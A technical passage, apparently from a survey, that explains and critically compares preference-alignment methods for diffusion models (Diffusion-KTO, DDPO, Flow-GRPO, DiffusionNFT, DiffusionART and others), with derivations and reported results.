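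Because 80% of its training images are liked ones, Diffusion-KTO partly resembles fine-tuning on preferred images alone. Such fine-tuning works well for Stable Diffusion v1.5 but made SDXL worse. Li and colleagues tested Diffusion-KTO only on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and v2.1, so the 80% share may not suit a stronger model.

### The user study

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared images from Diffusion-KTO with those from three other versions of Stable Diffusion v1.5. The 100 prompts were an equal mix of animation, concept art, paintings and photographs. The workers saw two images side by side in random order, without knowing which method had made each one, and chose the one they preferred.

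| Compared with | Diffusion-KTO preferred |
|---|---|
| Original model | 75% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred images | 72% |
| Diffusion-DPO, as released by its developers | 69% |

The study collected 300 responses in total. If these were split evenly, each percentage is based on 100 choices, and the 95% interval for the comparison with Diffusion-DPO is 59% to 77%. The advantage is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Automatic scorers also mostly favoured Diffusion-KTO.

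These results do not show that single labels are as useful as pairs, because every label came from a comparison. Even a difficult prompt therefore had at least one desirable image if there was a clear choice, which removed much of the zero-point problem before training. With a real like button, some difficult prompts would have only dislikes and some easy ones only likes. The study compares two ways of using the same choices, so it does not establish how Diffusion-KTO would perform on labels that people gave to one image at a time.

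Li and colleagues came closer to that situation with simulated users. In one experiment, the simulated user liked every image with an automatic aesthetic score of at least 7 and disliked the rest, regardless of the prompt. In another, the user liked copies of images with the red channel turned up and disliked the originals. Both fine-tuned models shifted toward the user's preferences, and the second made its images redder while mostly preserving their content. But the labels followed fixed rules, so the experiments didn't test the hardest features of human labels, such as accidental clicks and changing standards.

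For language models, Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether KTO depends on having both answers from each pair. They kept only one answer per prompt from a dataset of conversations, which removed 72% of the training data, and the resulting model still beat one trained with DPO on all the pairs. The labels again came from comparing answers, so the test supports training on one answer per prompt but doesn't show that labels can be collected without comparisons.

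### A threshold on scores

Bai and colleagues take a different approach to the missing zero point. Their method, threshold-guided optimisation, starts with a numerical score s for each image, such as a star rating or the output of a reward model. It picks one threshold s_0 for the whole dataset, usually the median score, and treats images at or above it as liked and the others as disliked. The loss is

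L = −E (1 + 5|s − s_0|) log σ(y R)

where y is again +1 or −1. The factor in front gives more weight to images far from the threshold, whose labels are less doubtful. An image one point away counts six times as much as an image at the threshold.

Diffusion-KTO includes its zero point in the objective, as Q, and recalculates it as the model changes. This method instead fixes the zero point in the labels, and training pushes R away from zero in both directions. Because the method uses log σ, images whose labels contradict the model keep a high weight. If a reward model gives a bad image a very high score, the first factor increases that image's influence further, so the method depends heavily on accurate scores.

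For a comparison based on human choices, Bai and colleagues scored the Pick-a-Pic images by how often people had preferred them and trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 on them. The table shows average ImageReward scores on three sets of test prompts.

| Training | Pick-a-Pic | PartiPrompts | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Preferred images only | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
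| Diffusion-KTO | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Threshold-guided | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The new method's small lead over Diffusion-KTO probably doesn't come from a better threshold between liked and disliked images. The paper describes its threshold as the median, which would put at least half of the images in the liked group, but it reports 237,530 liked and 690,538 disliked images. These counts are identical to Diffusion-KTO's, so both methods seem to have used the same labels. The lead therefore likely comes from the loss and the weights.

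Two other baselines in the same comparison, DSPO and a method that trains through a reward model, match the original model's scores to the last digit on two of the three prompt sets. Their fine-tuned weights probably never loaded, so the reported wins over them are weak evidence for the new method. All the judges were automatic, including GPT-5, which ranked the new method above every baseline.

In a separate experiment that used scores from the start, the researchers generated images for 10,000 prompts, scored them with a reward model and trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 for only 78 steps. Its ImageReward score rose from 0.14 to 0.35, while fine-tuning on just the images above the threshold raised it to 0.23. The images below the threshold and the extra weights accounted for more than half of the gain. They added very little on Meissonic, an image generator that fills in missing tokens instead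 of removing noise, where the full method scored 0.94 and fine-tuning on the images above the threshold scored 0.92. In a test on video, the method also beat a version of KTO, according to an automatic scorer.

Setting the threshold too high does more damage than setting it too low. On the HPS prompts, the ImageReward score was 0.67 with the threshold at the 10th percentile and 0.75 at the median, but about 0.52 at the 70th and 90th percentiles. A high threshold leaves few liked images to learn from.

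However, no single threshold can be right for every prompt. In the example with an easy and a hard prompt, the model should produce the image with a like probability of 0.4 more often and the one with 0.7 less often, but any shared threshold that accepts the first image also accepts the second. Bai and colleagues present a theorem that the labelling error shrinks as the scores and the threshold become more accurate, but their argument does not account for differences between prompts, which more data would not remove. They list this as a limitation and suggest separate thresholds for different prompts. Estimating those would require several scored images per prompt, which gives up some of the convenience of single labels.

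### Automated wins and losses

A checklist can provide an absolute standard for each image. *CompAlign* (Wan and Chang, 2025) introduces 900 prompts that place several people or objects in set positions, such as one on the left and another on the right, often with particular colours or textures. A program splits each prompt into yes-or-no questions, one for each object, and GPT-4o mini answers them for a given image. The image is labelled a win if at least half the answers are "yes" and a loss otherwise, and the model is fine-tuned on these labels with Diffusion-KTO's objective.

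This zero point doesn't depend on any other image, so CompAlign's labels are closer to a like button than Pick-a-Pic's are. But a score of 0.5 means different things for different prompts, and the paper describes the rule both as at least 0.5 and as more than 0.5. With six objects, the first version requires at least three correct answers and the second at least four. With two objects, the first accepts an image with one object wrong, while the second requires both to be right.

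Fine-tuning raised the average test score of Stable Diffusion v1.5 from 43.3% to 46.9% and that of Stable Diffusion 2 from 46.3% to 53.1%. For version 1.5, the score on texture prompts rose from 36.2% to 45.7%, but the score on colour prompts fell from 34.8% to 31.0%. The test set had only about 90 prompts, a tenth of the total, so the scores for individual categories are rough. GPT-4o mini also answered the test questions, so any systematic mistakes it makes could have affected both the training labels and the final scores.

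The training images came from two much stronger generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, which averaged 81% and 83% on the same test. Most of their images would therefore count as wins, and training again drew 80% of its examples from the winners. The model might have improved largely by imitating the stronger ones. Wan and Chang did not compare their method with ordinary fine-tuning on the winning images, so their results don't show how much the "lose" labels contributed.

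## Reinforcement learning from a reward

Most of the fine-tuning methods described so far learn from a fixed set of judged images. As the model changes, those images become a poorer guide to what it still gets wrong. Reinforcement learning instead scores new images from the model throughout training and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

Making an image more likely normally requires its probability, which takes a lot of computation to find for a diffusion model. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which avoids this by treating each denoising step as a decision, as D3PO does. Only the last step receives a reward, R(x_0, c), which is the reward of the finished image.

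With a random sampler, each step draws x_{t−1} from a normal distribution whose mean μ_θ comes from the network. If ν_t² is the variance of the step, then

log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² / (2ν_t²) + constant

The probability of a whole path is the product of these steps, so its logarithm is a sum. The gradient of the expected reward follows from the identity ∇p = p ∇log p:

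∇E[R] = E[R(x_0, c) Σ_t ∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)]

Suppose the network sets the mean for one pixel at 0.30 and the random noise moves it to 0.34. If the finished image scores above average, the update moves the mean towards 0.34, and if it scores below average, away from it. (This assumes that the average reward has first been subtracted, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged but makes the estimate less noisy.)

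The formula does not differentiate R, so R can be any score. However, it requires images generated with the current weights, which allows only one update per batch. A second version multiplies each term by the ratio p_θ/p_old, where p_old is the model that generated the batch, which allows several updates per batch. The ratio becomes unreliable when the two models differ too much, so DDPO clips it, as in PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

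Black and colleagues tested DDPO on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with rewards for small files, large files and high aesthetic scores. For the same number of scored images, DDPO reached higher rewards on all three than repeated rounds of reward-weighted training. They attribute this to reward-weighted training treating the whole image as one decision and using the denoising loss in place of the image's log-likelihood, so that it only approximately maximises the reward.

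The model learned to remove backgrounds when rewarded for smaller files, add fine noise when rewarded for larger ones, and turn realistic animals into artistic drawings when rewarded for higher aesthetic scores.

A fourth reward measured how well images matched prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". One AI model described each image, and another compared the description with the prompt. The original model never produced a dolphin riding a bike, so training on that prompt alone would probably have taught it nothing. It improved because the same network was also learning from easier prompts. The improvement extended to animals that were not in the training prompts and to a new activity, taking an exam, but most images also became more cartoon-like, which was unintended.

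### Staying close to the reference model

*DPOK*, developed at the same time, adds a KL penalty to the policy gradient. It used ImageReward as its only reward and mostly trained a separate model for each prompt, whereas DDPO trained on up to 398 prompts at once. The KL divergence between two distributions of finished images is too expensive to compute, so DPOK penalises every step instead:

τ Σ_t E KL(p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ‖ p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t, c))

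This sum is never smaller than the divergence between the distributions of finished images. Each term is also easy to compute, because the KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is ‖μ_θ − μ_ref‖²/(2ν_t²).

Both methods multiply every step's gradient by the same final reward. This gives the right gradient on average, but the estimate is noisy because a single image doesn't reveal which of its steps were good. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Less, Achieve More* that this problem is worst in the early steps, because the picture has barely formed, and that training the last steps mainly overfits small details. Their add-on, AdaScope, uses the estimated clean image x̂_0 to choose which steps to train. It starts at the step where the image's match with the prompt begins to change steadily and stops where the reward levels off.

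They report 66% better performance but describe the saving inconsistently, as a cut by 59% in one place and a cut to 59% of the original in another. The best range of steps may also depend on the task. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024) found that training only the last few denoising steps was often enough for robot policies.

### Flow-GRPO

Newer image models generally use flow matching with a deterministic sampler. Such a sampler has no random steps for a policy gradient to reinforce. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, therefore add noise during training. For a step of size h on the straight-line schedule, the sampler becomes

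x_{t−h} = x_t − h v + (h g_t²/2) s + g_t √h ε

where v is the network's velocity, s is the score computed from it, ε is fresh noise and g_t sets the amount of noise. The noise spreads the images out, and the score term pulls them back by the right amount. With small steps and an accurate network, the distribution at every noise level is the same as before.

The GRPO part of the name stands for group relative policy optimization, which comes from language models. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward to expect. GRPO replaces that network with the average of a group of outputs for the same prompt, as *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) explains. If the group's rewards are R_1 to R_G, image i has the advantage

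A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

This advantage takes the place of R in DDPO's clipped update, and a KL penalty on each step keeps the model near the reference.

Comparing images within a group removes the effect of prompt difficulty, which largely solves the zero-point problem. If people like 6 of 24 images for a hard prompt, each liked image has an advantage of 1.73 and each disliked image has an advantage of −0.58. If they like only one, its advantage is 4.80, so a rare success has a large effect. If every image in a group gets the same label, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal.

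In a test on writing text in images, adding too little noise slowed learning because the images in a group were too similar, while adding far too much ruined the images and left no reward to learn from. Training can still use lower-quality images. Liu and colleagues generated them in 10 steps instead of the usual 40, which made training over four times faster without lowering the final reward.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained separately on three rewards. The first, GenEval, uses an object detector to check the number, colour and position of objects. If a prompt asks for four giraffes and the image has three, the reward is 0.75. The second measures how accurately the image reproduces a given text, and the third is PickScore. The image-quality and ImageReward scores in the table are for images generated from a separate set of general prompts.

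| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on the trained task | Image quality (DeQA) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text accuracy | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text accuracy | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

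The KL penalty barely reduced performance on the trained tasks and prevented most of the damage elsewhere, but training took longer. With PickScore as the reward, removing the penalty led the model to produce nearly identical pictures in a single style from different starting noise, even though the quality scores were fine.

The GenEval training prompts came from the benchmark's own templates, with duplicates of the test prompts removed, so a high score was easier to reach than on an unfamiliar test. Still, the skill transferred to objects and counts that were not in the training prompts. The score rose from 0.64 to 0.90 on 20 new kinds of object. Training on prompts for two to four objects raised the score on prompts for five or six from 0.13 to 0.48.

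*Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, calls rewards from both rules and automated evaluators verifiable. The term fits a reward based on counting the giraffes in an image better than it fits PickScore, which only predicts what people would choose. Later work has also questioned the need for added noise, and *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) trains flow models without converting the sampler to a random one.

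### Sending the reward's gradient through the sampler

If the reward comes from a neural network, a developer can differentiate the reward. Reward backpropagation computes how each pixel should change to raise the reward, then works backwards through the sampler to find how the diffusion model's weights should change. DRaFT (Clark et al., 2023) and AlignProp (Prabhudesai et al., 2023) train image models this way.

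Write one sampling step as x_{t−1} = F_t(x_t, θ), and let J_t be the derivative of x_{t−1} with respect to x_t. By the chain rule,

dR/dθ = ∇R(x_0) · Σ_t J_1 J_2 … J_{t−1} ∂F_t/∂θ

A policy gradient uses one number from each image, its reward, while this formula uses a separate derivative for every pixel. Zheng and colleagues call the approach highly effective and show that Flow-GRPO can be seen as estimating the same gradient from samples. Flow-GRPO multiplies each random noise draw by the advantage of the resulting image, and the average of these products points in the direction that increases the reward.

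The need for derivatives rules out many rewards. PickScore and ImageReward are differentiable, but a file size, a count of detected objects and a person's click are not. To use human labels, a developer must first train a reward model on them.

The long product of derivatives can also make gradients explode. If every step enlarges a small change by 10%, 50 steps enlarge it about 117 times. Computing the product also requires storing the intermediate results of every pass through the network, which took more than 100 gigabytes in Yang and colleagues' estimate for D3PO. According to Zheng and colleagues, such methods can therefore train only the steps at low noise. Since composition forms at high noise, these methods should suit rewards for colour and detail better than rewards for layout.

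### DiffusionNFT

DDPO and Flow-GRPO learn from the path that led to each image, so they have to store that path and use a random sampler. DiffusionNFT (NFT stands for negative-aware fine-tuning) keeps only the finished images and adds new noise to them, as in ordinary diffusion training. In each round, Zheng and colleagues

1. generate a group of images for each prompt with the current sampling model, using any sampler;
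2. score the images and convert the scores into like probabilities;
3. add noise to the clean images at random noise levels;
4. train the network on the noised images with a loss that has a liked and a disliked part;
5. move the sampling model's weights part of the way towards the trained ones.

The conversion in step 2 is

r_i = 0.5 + 0.5 clip[(R_i − R̄)/Z, −1, 1]

where R̄ is the group's average reward, Z is a scale such as the standard deviation of all rewards, and clip limits the result to between −1 and 1. An average image gets 0.5, however hard the prompt. With a group mean of 0.6 and Z = 0.5, a reward of 0.9 becomes r = 0.8.

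The liked and disliked parts need two predictions, but DiffusionNFT trains only one network. Let v_old be the sampling model's velocity and v_θ the trained network's. The two implicit predictions are

v_θ⁺ = (1 − b) v_old + b v_θ

v_θ⁻ = (1 + b) v_old − b v_θ

The paper writes β for b, which is not the strength of a KL penalty. The liked prediction moves from the old velocity towards the trained one, and the disliked prediction moves equally far in the opposite direction. If u is the true velocity of the noised image, the loss is

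L = E[r ‖v_θ⁺ − u‖² + (1 − r) ‖v_θ⁻ − u‖²]

An image with r = 0.8 has four times as much weight in the liked part as in the disliked part. To fit both parts, v_θ must move towards the liked images and away from the disliked ones.

### Guidance built into the model

To find the best v_θ, write d = v_θ − v_old for the change in the network's prediction and e = u − v_old for the old model's error. The two implicit predictions are then v_old + bd and v_old − bd, and the loss becomes

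L = E[b² ‖d‖² − 2b(2r − 1) d·e + ‖e‖²]

For a given noisy image, this is lowest at

d = E[(2r − 1) e | x_t] / b

If the old model is accurate, its errors average to zero, which leaves d = 2E[r e | x_t]/b. Weighting the velocities by r and dividing by r_t gives the velocity v⁺ of the liked distribution, so E[r e | x_t] equals r_t (v⁺ − v_old). Zheng and colleagues call this quantity Δ. The optimum is therefore

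v_θ = v_old + (2/b) Δ = v_old + (2r_t/b)(v⁺ − v_old)

This is guidance towards the liked distribution with a weight of 2r_t/b. The trained network produces the guided prediction without a classifier or second model during sampling. The weight is 1 when b = 2r_t, and *MeanFlowNFT* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) confirms that this choice gives the liked distribution exactly.

In practice b is a constant, while r_t varies from one noisy image to the next. The example with two images, +1 and −1, shows the effect. Scores and velocities convert linearly, so the same weight applies to both. With b = 1:

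| Noisy value x_t | r_t | Guidance weight | Base score | Liked score | DiffusionNFT's optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.874 | 1.338 | 1.134 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.44 | −0.874 | −0.694 | −0.615 |

At x_t = 0, DiffusionNFT's optimum equals the liked score. At x_t = −1, where most of the possible clean images are bad, it falls short of the liked score. At x_t = 1, it overshoots the liked score and even slightly passes −0.625, the score of a model that produces only +1.

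The relation between the liked, disliked and old velocities gives another form of the change:

(2/b) Δ = (2/b) r_t (1 − r_t)(v⁺ − v⁻)

For a given gap between v⁺ and v⁻, the change is largest where r_t is 0.5 and is zero where all possible images are liked or all are disliked.

Zheng and colleagues found that training was stable with b near 1. They used either 1 or 0.1, choosing 0.1 for faster gains. At b = 0.1 and r_t = 0.5, the formula gives a guidance weight of 10, which is far too high to produce a sensible target. Training with b = 0.1 probably still works because the network moves only a little towards the target in each round before new images replace the old ones.

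### Results and ablations

Zheng and colleagues used DiffusionNFT to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium without classifier-free guidance. Before training, the model's GenEval score was 0.24 without guidance and 0.63 with it. Training on GenEval alone raised the unguided score to 0.98 within about 1,000 rounds. Flow-GRPO, which kept guidance, took more than 5,000 rounds to reach 0.95. Across four rewards, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in running time.

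They also trained one model on five rewards in turn: first PickScore, CLIP and HPSv2.1, then GenEval and text accuracy. The table compares this model with three Flow-GRPO models, each trained on a single reward.

| Model | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | −0.58 |
| Original, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.85 |
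| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 1.06 |
| Flow-GRPO on text accuracy | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.95 |
| Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 1.29 |
| DiffusionNFT on five rewards | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 1.49 |

The combined model nearly matches each specialist on its own task and beats the PickScore specialist. The gain on ImageReward is more independent evidence because ImageReward was not a training reward, although it predicts much the same preferences as PickScore.

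Removing the disliked part of the loss made the reward collapse almost at once. This differs from language models, where training on good answers alone works fairly well. Other choices affected stability too:

- Images from a deterministic sampler worked better than images from a random one, particularly for PickScore, which is sensitive to leftover noise.
- Giving more weight to high noise levels made training more stable, while favouring low noise levels made it collapse. This sits awkwardly with AdaScope's advice to skip the earliest steps, though the two methods use those steps differently.
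- Copying the trained weights to the sampling model after every round gave fast early progress and then a collapse. Changing the sampling model very slowly was stable but took too long.

All these rewards came from models and rules, but the loss can also use human binary labels directly, with r = 1 for a like and r = 0 for a dislike. Each image then trains only the prediction, liked or disliked, that matches its label. The optimum stays the same because an image's average label is its like probability. This requires neither a reward model nor the reference point that Diffusion-KTO uses.

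Training on human labels this way is difficult because it requires so many of them. Each round used 48 groups of 24 images, so 1,000 rounds would require about 1.15 million judgements, and training would have to pause while people made them. Raw labels would also not be centred on the group's average unless developers collected labels for the whole group and applied the same conversion. It is therefore important to know whether the method works with far fewer images per round.

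### Why DiffusionNFT can be unstable

The theory makes the collapse without disliked images puzzling, because the liked images alone should give the same direction. Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionART*, trace the problem to the assumption that the old model's errors average to zero. In practice, the velocity that the sampler uses differs from the average velocity of noised versions of its own finished images. Let m be this gap at x_t. The optimal change is then

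d = [2Δ + (2r_t − 1) m] / b

The second term is unrelated to reward. Training only on liked images moves the network across the gap, and training only on disliked images moves it the other way. When both are used, these effects cancel exactly only where r_t is 0.5. At low noise, the finished image's quality is easier to predict from the noisy image, so r_t moves away from 0.5 and the effects cancel less completely.

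Wan and colleagues also explain why a slowly changing sampling model helps. The term b²‖d‖² in the loss pulls the trained model back towards the sampling model, but it has no effect when the two are identical, as they are at the start of a round if the weights have just been copied. A sampling model that lags behind keeps this pull active. When they generated images with the lagging model but removed the pull from the loss, training still collapsed, so the benefit doesn't come from the images it generates. The right lag depends on the task, and training for text accuracy was unstable at the usual setting.

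Their method, DiffusionART, combines each group into one direction:

C = (1/K) Σ_i (R_i − R̄)(x_0^i − x̄_0)

where K is the size of the group and x̄_0 is its average image. Dividing C by its typical size gives G(c), which points from the low-scoring images towards the high-scoring ones. The network then learns to shift its velocity by this amount at every noisy image it met while sampling. With velocities that point towards noise, as here, the target is v_old − G(c). Because the target starts from the model's own velocity, the gap m never enters.

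Training updates the network twice on each batch. The second update also pulls the network back in proportion to how far the first moved it. To limit the change further, training ignores noisy images where the network has already moved too far and the update would move it farther.

Using one direction for a whole prompt is a rough approximation. The direction matches Δ up to scale when the input is pure noise, but at lower noise levels the best change depends on the particular image. If some good images of a dog show it running and others show it asleep, G(c) mixes features of both.

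DiffusionART was about as efficient as a carefully tuned DiffusionNFT on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and clearly more efficient on larger models. On FLUX.1-dev, it scored 0.97 on GenEval after 500 steps, compared with 0.85 for DiffusionNFT, whose settings the researchers had reused from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On HunyuanVideo, a 13-billion-parameter video model, DiffusionART reached a given visual-quality score in 63 GPU-hours, while DiffusionNFT took 1,401. The same reward model scored the videos in training and evaluation, so this comparison measures how quickly each method raises that score, not how much people prefer the videos.

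A version for pairs replaces the rewards with 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. With two videos per prompt, G(c) is the rescaled difference between them.

| Feedback | Videos per prompt | GPU-hours | Visual quality after 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward scores | 8 | 891 | 13.6 |
| Pairs | 2 | 261 | 12.2 |
| Pairs | 4 | 466 | 10.9 |
| Pairs | 8 | 883 | 12.1 |

The lower score with four videos suggests that much of the difference between the pair-based runs is chance. The run with two videos is still encouraging for human feedback because, at 32 prompts per step, it would have used about 12,800 comparisons, fewer than the 40,000 people made for D3PO's largest test. However, people would probably be less consistent than an automatic scorer, and they would have to label the videos during training.

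### Models that generate in a few steps

DiffusionNFT assumes that the network predicts the velocity at a single noise level. MeanFlow models instead predict the average velocity V between two noise levels, s and t, so that they can jump from one to the other:

x_s = x_t − (t − s) V(x_t, s, t)

Such a model can generate an image in as few as one to four steps. Huang and colleagues adapt DiffusionNFT to it with an identity that recovers the velocity at t:

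v(x_t, t) = V(x_t, s, t) + (t − s) dV/dt

The method applies DiffusionNFT's loss to this recovered velocity and continues to sample with V. In theory, improving the recovered velocity also improves V. But when the old and trained networks each used their own derivative dV/dt, the difference between the derivatives grew out of control and training collapsed. Using the old network's derivative for both fixed this.

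On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the four-step model had an ImageReward score of 1.45, compared with 1.41 for a DiffusionNFT model that took 40 steps. The four-step model was much worse at writing text, with an accuracy of 0.65 compared with 0.91. Applying DiffusionNFT to the same few-step model without the adaptation gave an ImageReward score of only 1.24, and doing so with another few-step model lowered the score from 1.03 to 0.15.

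For video, the four-step model scored 84.3 on VBench, a standard benchmark, while a 50-step model trained with reinforcement learning scored 82.6. The four-step model had already scored 83.7 before preference training, so most of its lead did not come from that training.

### A robot policy

Diffusion models can also control robots. A diffusion policy generates a short sequence of movements by removing noise, conditioned on recent observations. It usually learns by imitating 100 to 200 human demonstrations, so a new preference would normally require new demonstrations. *FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) trains on comparisons instead.

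A person compares pairs of randomly chosen moments from the robot's attempts, and a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from 1,024 such pairs. The reward for a sequence of movements is the sum of the rewards for the states it leads to. PPO then fine-tunes the policy as in DDPO, with DPOK's penalty on each denoising step. (The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign in an objective that training maximises, which taken literally would reward the policy for drifting away.)

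Chen and colleagues tested three preferences in simulation. In one task, a robot pushed a T-shaped block to a target and had to avoid part of the table. In the others, it stacked two blocks and had to centre them or line up their edges.

| Preference | Measure | Before | After | Task success before | Task success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid an area | Attempts that avoided it | 0% | 100% | 98% | 90% |
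| Centre the blocks | Final distance between centres | 3.9 cm | 0.9 cm | 88% | 92% |
| Line up the blocks | Final angle between them | 33° | 21° | 88% | 96% |

(The text describes the first measure as the share of attempts that entered the area, but the rest of the paper shows that it must be the share that avoided it.)

Avoiding the area lengthened the robot's route, and the average attempt went from 58 steps to 120. The stacking preferences matched the task, which may be why success rose.

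The reward model scored where the robot's tool was, not whether the block reached the target, so only the KL penalty preserved the original skill. With a very small penalty, the policy avoided the area but often failed to push the block into place. With a large penalty, it hardly changed its route.

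## Choosing between the approaches

Conditioning, direct fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can all use the same human judgements. They differ in the resources they need, their flexibility and, less obviously, their target distribution of images.

### What each approach needs

| | Classifier guidance | Label as an input | Diffusion-DPO, Diffusion-KTO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
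| Human labels | Binary; a few dozen can be enough for one fault | Binary, or pairs split into winners and losers | Pairs for DPO, binary for KTO | Any kind, usually through a reward model |
| Separate scorer | A small classifier | None | None | A reward model or a rule |
| New images during training | Optional | No | No | Throughout |
| Main use of memory in training | The classifier | One network | The network and a frozen reference copy | The network, older copies, reward models and, for Flow-GRPO, saved denoising paths |
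| Extra cost per image afterwards | A classifier gradient at each step | Little, if the bad label replaces the blank prompt | None | None |
| Strength after training | Adjustable through w | Adjustable through w | Fixed | Fixed |
| Distribution aimed at | Liked distribution at w = 1 | Liked distribution at w = 1 | For DPO, reference model reweighted by exp(f/τ), where f is the Bradley-Terry score | With a KL penalty, reference model reweighted by exp(R/τ), where R is the reward |

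Fine-tuning fixes the strength of the preference, but a developer who keeps the reference model can still strengthen or weaken the effect of fine-tuning with preference-guided diffusion (PGD), which doubles the sampling time. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many images the model will generate. Fine-tuning FLUX.1-dev with Diffusion-DPO took 422 GPU-hours in the PNAPO experiments. If an image normally takes five GPU-seconds, PGD would add that much sampling time after about 300,000 images.

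### Different targets from the same judgements

Suppose the reference model produces two images equally often, and people like the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6. Among the liked images, the first makes up 0.9/1.5 = 60% and the second 0.6/1.5 = 40%.

Suppose a developer makes pairs from the same judgements. A rater labels each image independently. If the rater likes only one image, that image wins, and otherwise a coin flip decides. The first image wins outright with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The two labels agree with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, and the first image wins half of those cases, so it wins 0.36 + 0.29 = 65% of the time overall. With τ = 1, DPO's optimal model reproduces these odds, so the shares are 65% and 35%.

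The table gives the better image's share for three prompts. The last column uses the like probability itself as the reward.

| Like probabilities | Conditioning on a like | DPO, coin for ties | DPO, ties dropped | KL-penalised reward, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 60% | 65% | 86% | 57% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% | 80% | 94% | 65% |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 80% | 65% | 86% | 57% |

Suppose people like image A with probability r_A and image B with probability r_B. Conditioning on likes depends on the ratio of these probabilities. Training on pairs, with ties broken by a coin toss, depends on their difference, because A wins with probability (1 + r_A − r_B)/2. The two methods agree only if the images are equally liked or their like probabilities sum to 1, as 0.8 and 0.2 do. Conditioning therefore changes the model most on prompts where likes are rare. Training on coin-toss pairs gives the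 two images the same shares on easy and hard prompts if the difference is the same.

No single τ makes DPO match conditioning on every prompt. DPO with coin-toss pairs would need τ = 1.53 to match it on the first prompt and τ = 0.45 on the last. The rule for ties matters more here than the choice between conditioning and DPO, since dropping ties raises the first image's share from 65% to 86%. Flow-GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within each group. With two images and exact like probabilities as rewards, this removes the effect of the size of the gap between their rewards, so the first two prompts would end up with the same shares.

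Different algorithms can approach the same target. Jiao and colleagues prove that soft best-of-N sampling from the unchanged model also approaches the KL-penalised optimum, if the sampling and the objective use the same τ.

### Comparisons on shared data

Li and colleagues compared Diffusion-KTO with five other methods on Stable Diffusion v1.5. The table shows the percentage of prompts from the Pick-a-Pic test set for which automatic scorers rated Diffusion-KTO's image higher.

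| Compared with | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward | CLIP | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.0 | 85.2 | 87.2 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Supervised training on preferred images | 56.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 | 54.6 |
| Conditional training ("good image", "bad image") | 50.6 | 73.6 | 65.2 | 62.8 | 60.4 |
| D3PO | 68.0 | 73.6 | 71.6 | 56.8 | 55.6 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 74.2 | 61.8 | 78.4 | 53.2 | 51.6 |
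| AlignProp | 86.8 | 96.6 | 84.4 | 96.2 | 90.2 |

Every figure is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 prompts. With 500 prompts, a result below about 54.4% could be a tie. The aesthetic result against conditional training and two of the five results against Diffusion-DPO are below that level.

The comparison does not control for differences in training. Li and colleagues trained the supervised and conditional models themselves and ran D3PO with its official code, but they used the released versions of Diffusion-DPO and AlignProp. Diffusion-KTO trained for 10,000 steps with eight images per step, or 80,000 images. The standard Diffusion-DPO recipe uses 2,048 image pairs per step, so it processes that many images in about 20 steps.

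Diffusion-KTO beats the original model on CLIP in 62% of cases but beats AlignProp in 96%, so the released AlignProp model probably follows prompts less well than the model it started from. The AlignProp row is therefore a poor test of reward backpropagation in general.

Jiang and colleagues published a broader comparison in February 2026. They used six automatic scorers to measure win rates against the original model on two sets of prompts. The table gives the average of the 12 win rates, in percent.

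| Method | SDXL | Stable Diffusion v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MaPO | 60.8 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 65.2 | 63.8 |
| Diffusion-KTO | – | 69.9 |
| SPO | 76.9 | 61.0 |
| PGD | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| cPGD | 70.8 | 68.8 |
| Diffusion-DPO with PGD added | 74.8 | 66.1 |
| SPO with cPGD added | 82.2 | 71.7 |

MaPO trains on preference pairs and needs no reference model. SPO is partly online because it trains auxiliary reward models while fine-tuning the diffusion model, so Jiang and colleagues exclude it from their direct comparison of offline methods.

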